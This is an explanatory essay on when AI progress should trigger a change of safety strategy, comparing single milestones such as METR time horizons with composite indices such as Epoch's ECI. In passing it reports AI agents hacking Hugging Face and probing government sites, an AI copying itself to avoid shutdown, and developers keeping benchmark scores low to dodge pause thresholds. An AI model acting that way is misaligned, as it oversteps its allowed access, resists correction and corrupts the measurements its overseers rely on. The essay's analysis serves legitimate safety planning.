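# Composite indicators or a single milestone: how to decide when AI progress calls for a change of safety strategy

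## What a strategy trigger is and how it can fail

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, whether people misuse it or its developers lose control of it. The charitable funders, research groups, government bodies and AI company teams working on this must plan without knowing when AI will become capable enough to transform or endanger the world. When evidence about AI progress changes their estimate of that date, they may change their plans.

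A *pivot* is a deliberate change of strategy by a funder, research group, developer or government in response to evidence about AI progress. A *trigger* is a condition, set in advance, that starts a pivot once it is met. Some people who favour triggers would base them on one clear event or measurement. Others would combine many signals in an index, a pool of forecasts or a set of charts that people judge together.

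### Three recent pivots

Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, committed $168 million to AI safety and security work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives as one reason for the increase that its staff and many experts now expect transformative AI sooner than they did before. The evidence it lists is varied: rapid gains in capability, the rise of AI coding agents, revenue growth at AI companies, and the programme head's own daily use of the models.

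ARIA, a British government research agency, dropped a project for a similar reason. Its Safeguarded AI programme had planned to fund a team to build specialised AI systems that could use the programme's mathematical safety tools. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple says that the last four or five leading models had each beaten expectations, and that measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, showed the same. General-purpose models would probably soon do much of what the team was meant to achieve. ARIA stopped the selection shortly before applications closed and put its effort into the tools instead.

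OpenAI changed its strategy in August 2026 by pausing some training. Its agents had hacked the AI startup Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that Astra, a model still in development, might reach the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability in the company's safety framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) on the newest models the company meant to release. The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer.

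Only OpenAI describes acting on a condition it had written down beforehand, though an unplanned incident also contributed. At ARIA, Dalrymple had not considered stopping until a colleague asked, "What if we just stop it right now?"

### Why fix the condition in advance

Some kinds of safety work take much longer than others to have an effect. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques are most valuable in the 2027 scenario. Outreach to school students, or support for candidates in junior political offices, is far more valuable if full automation is one or two decades away. An organisation that does both kinds of work needs some way of knowing when to shift effort between them.

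Planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI) cannot wait until its arrival date becomes clear. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that the uncertainty will probably last until events are upon us, when only knee-jerk responses remain. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers on the ground can see it plainly and plan for it, but once they are in the mist they cannot agree on whether they have entered it. That disagreement counts against any trigger worded as loosely as "when AGI arrives".

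Changing strategy also has drawbacks, which give people a motive to put it off. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security standards, and its expanded monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the model use it covers. When the careers charity 80,000 Hours narrowed its focus to AI, it acknowledged that the shift had downsides and that people with other views on timelines might disagree with the decision.

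People can also explain evidence away, or ask for evidence that would come too late. The essay *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* quotes a researcher who, when asked what would change their mind about the danger, answered, "An AI takes control of a data center." One anecdote is weak support for a claim about people in general. But if people write down their threshold, others can challenge it while there is still time to lower it.

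A written condition can also help people who disagree commit to the same plan. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) points out that people who expect a dangerous capability soon and people who expect it never to appear can accept the same commitment to act if it does. The second group expects to pay for little beyond testing. But the wording has to be exact. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's promise to pause at only 25 percent, partly because it set no clear thresholds for pausing.

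### False alarms, misses and lead time

A *false alarm* is a trigger that fires when the facts don't warrant a pivot. A *miss* is a trigger that fires too late or not at all when the facts do warrant one. If AI progress had stalled after November 2025, ARIA's decision would have been a false alarm, and the programme would have lacked systems that nobody else was building. If ARIA had carried on, it might have spent a whole funding phase on abilities that were coming anyway.

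*Lead time* is the time between a trigger firing and the moment the new strategy must be working. Some changes of strategy need much more of it than others, so a trigger that fires early enough for a developer can be far too late for a funder. A developer can halt a training run almost at once. Coefficient Giving approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation, but it notes that organisations need calendar time to hire and expand, which makes money today worth more than money in two years. *We need unhobbled donors* likewise says that new researchers need time to find their bearings and that institutions ideally need years to earn policymakers' trust.

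One remedy is a buffer. The Carnegie Endowment describes commitments that take effect when tests suggest a dangerous capability is near, before it is clearly present. A buffer adds lead time but also causes more false alarms, because some models that come close to the threshold will not cross it soon.

### How sure to be before pivoting

Decision theory offers a simple rule for trading the two errors against each other. Let p be the probability that the facts warrant a pivot, C_false the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss. Pivoting carries an expected loss of (1 − p) × C_false, and staying put carries an expected loss of p × C_miss. Pivoting is the better choice when its expected loss is the smaller one, which works out as:

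p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020), drawing on earlier work by Elkan, gives this formula for automated classifiers. The threshold is the harm from a false alarm divided by the sum of the harms from a false alarm and a miss. If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 9, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 percent. At a 20 percent probability that a pivot is needed, the expected harm is 1.8 units from staying put and 0.8 from pivoting, so the organisation should pivot even though the alarm is probably false. If both errors are equally harmful, the threshold rises to 50 percent.

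The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out the relative harms that a threshold implies. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, a study of screening for opioid misuse, interprets a 10 percent treatment threshold as a judgement that a missed case does nine times the harm of a needless treatment. A 25 percent threshold implies a ratio of three. *What’s the short timeline plan?*, an essay from a member of the AI testing group Apollo Research, argues that a chance above 10 percent of AI replacing top researchers by 2027 is enough to require a plan. By the same formula, this threshold implies that lacking a needed plan is nine times as bad as making an unneeded one. Making a plan takes little effort compared with the harm of being caught without one, so the threshold is if anything too high.

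The warning-shot essay cites a study in which sceptics said that one alarming finding, an AI able to copy itself and avoid shutdown, would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 percent. If we use 1 percent as p, they should still not change strategy unless a miss would do at least 99 times as much harm as a false alarm. That ratio is easy to believe for a minor precaution, but it would be disputed for a long halt to AI development.

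Medicine has used such thresholds for longer, and *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) shows how to correct the simple formula. Acting in time does some harm itself and does not prevent all the harm of a miss, so C_miss should include only the net harm that a timely response would have prevented. In the paper's example, a model estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is cancerous. A missed cancer counts as 95 units of harm, a cancer found in time as 15, and a needless operation as 5. Finding the cancer therefore prevents 80 units of harm, and the threshold is 5 / (5 + 80), about 6 percent. The correction matters for AI because an organisation has less reason to declare an emergency if it has no good plan for one. If a disaster does 9 units of harm but the new strategy would avert only a third of that, C_miss is 3 and the threshold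 rises from 10 to 25 percent.

The same model shows the trade-off between missed cancers and false alarms. With a threshold of 6 percent, it flagged 98 percent of the cancers but also 39 percent of the benign tumours. With a threshold of 50 percent, it flagged only 10 percent of the benign tumours but caught just 76 percent of the cancers. The right threshold depends on how much harm each error does in a given place, so the data alone can't determine it. Two organisations that agree on every fact about AI may therefore need different triggers.

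A harder problem is that the rule assumes p is calibrated. Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 30 percent, for example, about 30 should have cancer. Doctors can check this against past patients, but transformative AI arrives only once, so nobody can check a forecast of it in the same way. Still, the rule can tolerate rough estimates. If the threshold is 10 percent, the decision is the same whether the true probability is 20 percent or 40 percent.

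### Whether a pivot can be undone

The formula assigns each error a fixed loss, but people can undo some errors. The usual argument for switching early is that a group that turns to urgent work can turn back if it finds it has decades left, whereas a group that stays with slow projects when two years remain cannot recover the time. Forethought adds that work aimed at short timelines builds a research community that can later take up other problems. If an organisation could reverse a false alarm quickly enough to cut the loss from 1 unit to a quarter of a unit, the threshold in the earlier example would fall from 10 percent to under 3 percent.

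That argument holds for some pivots much better than for others. A pause in training is easy to end. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that by late September 2026 OpenAI had halted training again and said that it expected to "hit pause" in future. A funder that spends its reserves cannot get them back. Interruptions can also do lasting damage to slow projects. Ord, writing for Forethought, lists new research fields, social movements and doctorates among the things that produce results only after years, and estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact. Abandoning such work for three years can set it back by more than three years, since students and staff move on.

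Credibility is also hard to restore. Ord warns that if a widely publicised year passes without incident, the public may dismiss the people who named it. Such a false alarm makes the next warning less effective, even if that warning is right.

An organisation can limit these losses by changing only part of its strategy. Coefficient Giving set up one team to plan for transformative AI within a few years, while its other teams hedge across different dates. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord recommends that governments take a similar approach, hedging against early AI while building the institutions and treaties that may take many years. Waiting can also be sensible, even with p above the threshold, if a much better measurement is due next month and a month's delay would do little harm.

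### From a single event to a forecast aggregate

An *indicator* is any measured quantity that people take as evidence of how close dangerous or transformative AI is. Triggers differ in how many indicators they use and who combines them.

| Kind of trigger | What makes it fire | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single event | Something specified happens | An AI system takes control of a data center |
| Single measure | One quantity passes a set value | The computing power used to train a model |
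| Composite index | A number calculated from several indicators by a fixed formula passes a set value | The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmark results |
| Dashboard | People look at several indicators side by side and judge that the time has come | Model capabilities, company revenue and staff experience, viewed together |
| Forecast aggregate | A combination of many people's probability estimates passes a set value | The community forecast for AGI on the prediction site Metaculus |

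The first two rows are *milestones*, meaning one specified event, or one specified value of one measure, that has either been reached or not. They differ from the other three only in degree. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It is a single number, but it averages over many tasks that someone chose, and ARIA looked at METR's results across several models before it acted.

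Other single numbers combine even more inputs. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a limit on the expected yearly harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks. It calculates this harm by multiplying the number of attacks by the chance of success and the damage per success, then adding up the results for several kinds of attack. It describes many of the inputs as its own illustrative estimates. At the far end of the range, people who judge a dashboard still have to make a single decision about whether to pivot.

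### Five tests for a trigger

The choice between these designs depends on five tests. *Error* is how often the trigger produces false alarms and misses, weighted by the harm each causes. *Lead time* is whether the trigger fires early enough for the new strategy to work. Training compute gives good lead time because a regulator can know how much will be used before the model exists. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) favours compute as a trigger for a pause for this reason, but acknowledges that it is an indirect proxy for risk and that better algorithms steadily reduce the computing power a dangerous model needs.

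*Clarity* is whether everyone can tell that the trigger has fired, and *agreement* is whether the parties who must act together accept that it has. Developers' current thresholds do poorly on both. Anterola and colleagues find that these thresholds differ widely and often rest on private tests, so outsiders can hardly verify that one has been crossed.

Planners who adapt water infrastructure to climate change use a comparable list. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* judges warning signs by measurability, timeliness, reliability, convincibility and institutional connectivity (roughly, their link to the bodies that must act). That list has no counterpart to the fifth test, *resistance to manipulation*. Sea level is unaffected by what a tide gauge shows, but an AI developer that must stop training when a score passes a set value has a reason to keep the score below it. Anterola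 and colleagues warn that when one company adopts a weaker trigger, its competitors come under pressure to do the same.

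## The case for one clear milestone

Advocates of a single milestone put clarity and agreement ahead of the other tests. They accept that one event captures only part of what is happening in AI. But a strategy often depends on what other people will do, so a rough signal that everyone sees together can be more useful than a precise one that each person works out alone.

### Common knowledge among three funders

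Suppose funders A, B and C are each thinking of moving money into urgent work that will succeed only if all three pay for it. If they all move, each gains 1 unit of value. If a funder moves but at least one of the others doesn't, it loses 2. So it makes sense for A to move only if the chance that B and C will both move is above two-thirds.

Funders A, B and C each study mixed evidence in private, and each has an 80 percent chance of concluding that the time has come to move. Suppose A reaches that conclusion. If B and C judge independently, the chance that both agree is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent, which is slightly too low for A to act. B and C make the same calculation, so none of them moves, even if all three believe that they should move together.

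Private messages help less than one might expect, because each one removes one doubt but leaves another. If A learns in confidence that B and C agree, they still don't know what A thinks, so A expects them not to act and doesn't act either. If B then learns A's view, also in confidence, B still doesn't know whether A knows that B has learned it.

A public event removes all these doubts at once. If the three funders sit in the same room and watch an AI system pass a famous test, each knows that it passed, that the others know it passed, that the others know everyone knows, and so on without end. Game theorists call this *common knowledge*. The funders must also have agreed beforehand that this test was the one that counted, because common knowledge of the result doesn't settle what they should do.

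### Focal points and public signals

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how people can settle on the same choice without talking. He asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. These answers had no advantage over the alternatives except that they stood out, which made them *focal points*. Schelling applied the idea to limits in war. Enemies can keep to a limit of "no gas" without negotiating, whereas "some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and against whom. A milestone such as "an AI solves a famous open problem" stands out in a way that a score of 0.63 on a weighted index does not.

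Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin worked out how strongly people should lean on a signal that they share. In the model in their *Social Value of Public Information* (2002), each person sees one public signal and one private signal, and wants both to be right and to match the others. The weight that each person gives to the public signal is

α / (α + β(1 − r))

Here α is the precision of the public signal, β is the precision of the private one, and r, between 0 and 1, is how much people care about matching each other. If the two signals are equally precise and nobody cares about matching, the public signal gets half the weight. If r is 0.8, the public signal gets 83 percent, because it is also the best available guide to what everyone else will do.

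This helps a group act together, but everyone also shares the public signal's errors, so a mistaken milestone would cause a false alarm in every organisation at once. Morris and Shin showed that a more accurate public signal can even leave people worse off. Lars Svensson pointed out in 2006 that this happens in their model only if the private signals are more than eight times as precise as the public one. Few funders could claim that their private information about AI is that much more precise than published measurements.

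METR's graph of time horizons has become a public signal of this kind. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described the tech world as hanging on the graph's latest update. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the graph "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal." Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the graph helped inspire calls for a slowdown, including from computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and US Senator Bernie Sanders, before the idea reached the front pages in summer 2026.

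### Rules, standards and tripwires

A clear milestone also makes it harder for people to change their minds about what they promised. In the legal scholar Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), a *rule* sets out in advance what people may do, as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour does. A *standard*, such as a ban on "excessive" speed, leaves a judge to decide afterwards. Rules take more effort to write but less to follow and apply. "Pause when the 50 percent time horizon passes 24 hours" is a rule, and "pause when AI becomes dangerous" is a standard. Economists have a rule for recessions, the Sahm rule, which relies on the unemployment rate alone.

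Kaplow's analysis supports rules mainly for situations that come up often enough to justify the effort of writing one, and transformative AI will arrive only once. Defenders of a single milestone can reply that developers would apply the rule to every new model. They can also argue that a standard needs a judge whom all sides accept, and no such judge exists for AI.

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) shows what such rules could look like for developers. A *tripwire capability* is an ability that could pose a catastrophic risk and would call for strong precautions. In an *if-then commitment*, a developer commits to having precautions Y in place if a model has tripwire capability X, and to delaying the model if necessary. One of Karnofsky's six tripwires is an AI that can "automate and/or dramatically accelerate" the research that produces better AI.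 The others concern weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and persuasion.

Karnofsky says a tripwire should correspond to a plausible way of causing harm, such as one with a substantial chance of $10 billion in damage or a smaller but real chance of $100 billion. The precautions it triggers should be hard enough to need preparation, because a developer can take easy ones now. The capability should also be one that might appear fairly soon.

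The tripwire should be specific enough to guide what Karnofsky calls a *limit eval*, the hardest relevant test that is practical to run. For biological weapons, this might test whether a model can guide an amateur through a harmless task of equal difficulty. Developers can rely on cheaper tests while models still fail them, since a model that can't answer questions about pathogens can't guide an amateur. Once models pass the cheaper tests, developers can get reassurance only from the limit eval. If a model passes that too, Karnofsky would have the developer assume that the danger may be real and act.

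### Whether AI will have a fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI risk, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no event will serve as a clear signal to act. The essay begins with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for students sitting with two actors who ignored it. When three real students sat together, nobody reported it in five of the eight groups. Each student tried to look calm while checking how the others were reacting, so they all saw calm people.

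Smoke is better evidence of fire than an alarm is, but on Yudkowsky's account the alarm works because it creates common knowledge, after which nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expected no such alarm for AI. Even the people closest to a breakthrough can misjudge how far away it is. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and he flew two years later. Researchers judge the distance by how hard the work feels with their current tools, and it will keep feeling hard until shortly before the breakthrough. People will be able to call each new achievement a special case because of some feature it has. Yudkowsky concluded that people who say they will act once the signal comes will never act.

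Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, replied in *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021) that real fire alarms rarely create common knowledge of a fire, because most people who hear one suspect a drill or burnt toast. Groups also respond to many dangers that never set off an alarm. People hold back largely out of embarrassment, which mounting evidence or a respected person who speaks first can reduce. If Grace is right, there is more hope that people will respond to AI, and less need for one decisive event to prompt them.

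The events of 2026 offer a test of the disagreement. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years earlier, he and many other computer scientists used to say that before AI could take over the world, they would see agents break out of containment and hack websites. Then AI would solve the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical questions worth $1 million each. They said, "*That* will be the time to panic!" By September 2026, Aaronson judged that these prophecies had come true. Yet he describes people who respond to each new feat by saying that nobody ever doubted it, and then naming another that would really change their minds.

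This is close to what Yudkowsky predicted. But the computer scientists had only made a remark, and nobody had committed to anything. A fire alarm works partly because a building's owners install it, tell everyone what it means and hold drills. Advocates of a trigger want the same preparation for AI, including a specific event, a specific response and signed commitments from the people who must carry it out.

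### What makes a milestone informative

A good milestone should be easy to see and evaluate, directly test something that matters, and have no trivial way of being met. Chess was easy to evaluate but didn't test thinking directly. People took it as a test of thinking because human players need to think, and then computers mastered it by searching through moves. The first book by an AI would have been a poor milestone because there was a trivial way to meet it. A program called Racter produced one in 1984, and its publisher had little reason to print the nonsense inside except that a computer had written it.

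Real work makes a safer test than an artificial task. A milestone such as "an AI fixes half of the open faults in a random sample of public software projects" would be hard to meet by a fluke, and changing the percentage would make it harder or easier. Its weakness is that if AI can fix a certain kind of fault, people will soon have it fix them all, leaving only the faults it can't handle in later samples.

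### How METR measures time horizon

Time horizon has become the leading single measure because it expresses difficulty in a unit that anyone can understand. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it with 170 tasks, most of them in software. The shortest took people a second and the longest about 30 hours. METR paid skilled people to try most of the tasks, and took an average of the times of those who succeeded. It then ran each AI model on the same tasks and fitted a curve that relates the model's chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

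ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

A higher value of a means a more capable model, and b is how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50 percent the left side is zero, so the 50 percent time horizon is 2^(a/b). With t in minutes, a model with a = 3 and b = 0.6 has a horizon of 2⁵, or 32 minutes. It would succeed about 37 percent of the time on a one-hour task, and 80 percent of the time on a task of about six and a half minutes.

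METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50 percent horizon of two hours does not mean that a model has an even chance on every two-hour task, or that it can work alone for two hours.

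The human times come from people who are new to the project. Kwa and colleagues found that, on some of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A job that took a contractor two hours might take a staff member 7 to 24 minutes.

In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The report's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

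Some of the new tasks call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A trigger based on the 27-hour figure would not cover either ability, even though choosing what to test is a large part of research.

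Still, a single public number makes it easy for people to find out that they were wrong. Greenblatt (2025) had thought that very fast progress might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, and he acknowledged in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that it had not. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a 24-hour horizon. By March this looked much too low, as she admitted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

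### What a trigger at eight hours would have required

Suppose a group of funders had agreed in 2025 to change strategy when a model reached a time horizon of eight hours, a full working day. Claude Opus 4.6 was the first serious candidate. Cotra gives METR's estimate of its horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because few tasks were long enough to challenge the model.

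The human times were uncertain too. METR (2026) estimated in a research note that correcting for this might lower the horizons of leading models by about 30 percent, and could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60 percent. The funders' decision would have depended on which figure they had agreed to use:

| Reading of Claude Opus 4.6 | Horizon | Above eight hours? |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 12 hours | Yes |
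| Lower end of the confidence interval | 5.3 hours | No |
| Central estimate, cut by 30 percent | 8.4 hours | Barely |
| Central estimate, cut by 60 percent | 4.8 hours | No |
| Horizon at 80 percent success, if a fifth as long | About 2.4 hours | No |

The last row uses the typical gap that Kwa and colleagues found between the two success rates. A workable trigger would thus have to specify the success rate, the version of the task suite, whether the central estimate is enough, and what happens if METR later revises the figure.

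METR has revised its figures more than once. It replaced its original task suite with Time Horizon 1.1, which added longer tasks and dropped flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the change, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method. Nguyen and Fithian later refitted the data from 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than a jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. Nguyen and Fithian also note that for 29 percent of the tasks, the human time is an expert's estimate because METR had no valid measurement.

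These problems matter less than they seem to, because growth is so fast. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. When horizons double every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 changes the date of a trigger by a little over four months. That difference might be serious for a developer, but a funder whose projects take years would hardly notice it, and would lose more by spending those months debating the table above.

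A higher threshold, such as 24 hours, would have had a worse problem, because METR could not measure it reliably. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that AI's most famous chart "might be obsolete soon". On 8 May, METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Nguyen and Fithian show the chart ending that month with Claude Mythos. Funders who had chosen 24 hours would have had no trustworthy reading until the November report, more than six months later. At the current pace, horizons more than triple in that time.

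A milestone also depends on someone measuring it. METR does not promise to test every model, and in May it had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. It publishes results only once a model is public, so a system that a developer is still using in secret can't set off a trigger based on METR's chart.

### The results that changed Patel's mind

The case for milestones depends on salient events being able to change people's minds. They changed the mind of Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast many AI researchers follow. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

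Progress in mathematics was a major reason, and Patel recounts it as a series of steps that anyone can recognise. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 an AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel had long argued that models lack basic abilities to learn, and in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he still rejects the idea that current systems could automate all office work. But the results convinced him that AI can manage without some of the abilities it lacks. A model that can't ask profound questions had solved one of the hardest problems in mathematics, and AI research consists largely of well-defined problems whose answers are easy to check.

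The example supports milestones only in part. Patel also relied on other evidence, including METR's finding that progress at Anthropic on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier. He had not said in advance that the Millennium problems would convince him. People also made different forecasts after the same events. In a debate that Patel published two weeks later as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* scenario, put the chance above 50 percent. Both still thought the world needed a plan. Under the cost rule for triggers, a 20 percent chance can be enough to act on, so people with different forecasts can agree on a trigger.

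### Milestones that come too late or mean too little

A clear milestone can still come too late to be useful. Suppose that in early 2025 a funder needed three years to prepare for models that can do a month of human work, or 167 hours. Horizons were then doubling every seven months, or about five times in three years, so the funder would have set its trigger at roughly 4.7 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours in late 2025, which would have set off the trigger. But with a doubling time of 3.6 months, models would go from five hours to 167 in only 18 months, half the time the funder needs. To give three years' notice at that pace, the trigger would have to be at about ten minutes, a level that models had already passed when METR published its first graph.

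This problem gets worse as the milestone gets more dramatic. An AI that fully automates AI research would be unmistakable, but a new research field or a treaty could not be ready in time if work on it began only then. Karnofsky's tripwires avoid some of this difficulty because the developer prepares its precautions in advance and only needs to have them in place by the time the tripwire is reached. A funder cannot prepare first and spend later, because its preparation is the spending itself.

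A milestone can also arrive without the change people expected from it. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that a year earlier many people expected software output to explode once AI could write nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point. They release software somewhat faster, but the benefit to users remains unclear, and the companies still need their engineers. A funder that had made "AI writes all the code" its trigger for an emergency would have raised a false alarm.

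Time horizon could mislead in the same way. METR (2026) warned in January that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates extrapolated from METR's chart with two developers' internal figures. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. At METR's current rate, a 33-fold gap would take about five doublings, or 18 months, to close. It may take longer, because Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon was growing more slowly than the extrapolation.

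Developers could also reach a fixed value, or avoid it, without any real change in their models' ability. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the range from one to four hours, which decided the rankings for much of 2025, contained only 14 tasks, and that their topics were public. A laboratory could train on similar tasks, even by accident, and lengthen its model's measured horizon. If a long horizon obliged the laboratory to pause, it would have a reason to keep the measured horizon short. With so few tasks in that range, a handful of changed results could decide whether a model reaches the fixed value.

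## The case for a composite capability index

Advocates of a composite index want a trigger that does not depend on a few tasks in one test. Their main example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many *benchmarks*, fixed sets of questions or tasks used to score AI models. Epoch AI says the current version combines 41. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Epoch AI wrote the paper with safety researchers from Google DeepMind, which also funded the work, but Epoch AI runs the index independently.

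### Why single benchmarks wear out

A benchmark can't separate two models that both fail everything, or two that both get everything right. GPT and GPT-2, two early OpenAI models, would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, a test of common sense from 2019. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to stop distinguishing between new models within one to three years. A funder with a ten-year plan that used a benchmark score as its trigger for changing strategy would have to replace the benchmark several times.

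An index joins easy and hard benchmarks into one long scale, so a new test can take over when an old one stops being useful. METR's time horizon had no such replacement ready in May 2026, when models outgrew its tasks. The index has a milder form of this weakness. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard those benchmarks are. This makes the scale least certain at the top, where a trigger would usually sit.

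The index is also cheap and quick to update because it relies mostly on existing results. METR has to pay skilled people to attempt its tasks, whereas the calculation in the 2025 paper took a few seconds. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported its score in *The Epoch Brief* two days later.

A developer would find it harder to manipulate 41 benchmarks than one. Ho and colleagues looked for signs of manipulation by comparing benchmarks that developers quote in their announcements with those they don't. Models looked more capable on the quoted ones by less than three months' worth of progress, and the difference could easily have been due to chance. This is reassuring about 2025, but no developer then had to stop training when its score passed a set value.

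### How the index infers ability

The ECI borrows from *item response theory*, a method that educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. The method estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Epoch AI treats AI models as the students and whole benchmarks as the questions. Its formula is

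score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here score(m, b) is the share of benchmark b that model m should get right, from 0 to 1. C_m is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as its ECI, and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The slope α_b is how sharply scores on b rise with capability. The function σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, x is zero and the expected score is 50 percent.

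METR fits the same kind of curve, but it measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes people. Epoch AI infers difficulty from the models' results, so it doesn't need data on how long people take. It also doesn't assume anything about how capability rises with time or computing power, so any trend in the index comes from the scores.

Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI consists of visual puzzles.

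| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models well when their ability is close to its difficulty, but outside that narrow range nearly all models score very high or very low. WeirdML separates models less sharply, but over a much wider range of ability.

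### A worked example

The index can compare models that never took the same test. Suppose Model W has taken only an easy benchmark and Model Y only a hard one, and both scored 50 percent. We can't tell from those two scores alone how far apart the models are.

Model X has taken both, and scored 73 percent on the easy benchmark and 27 percent on the hard one. Suppose both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1. If s is a model's score on a benchmark, the formula can be rearranged to give the model's capability:

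C_m = D_b + ln(s / (1 − s)) / α_b

For X's score of 73 percent on the easy benchmark, the last term is about 10, so X is 10 points above that benchmark. For its score of 27 percent on the hard benchmark, the term is about −10, so X is 10 points below that one. The hard benchmark is therefore 20 points harder than the easy one. Since W is level with the easy benchmark and Y with the hard one, Y is 20 points more capable than W.

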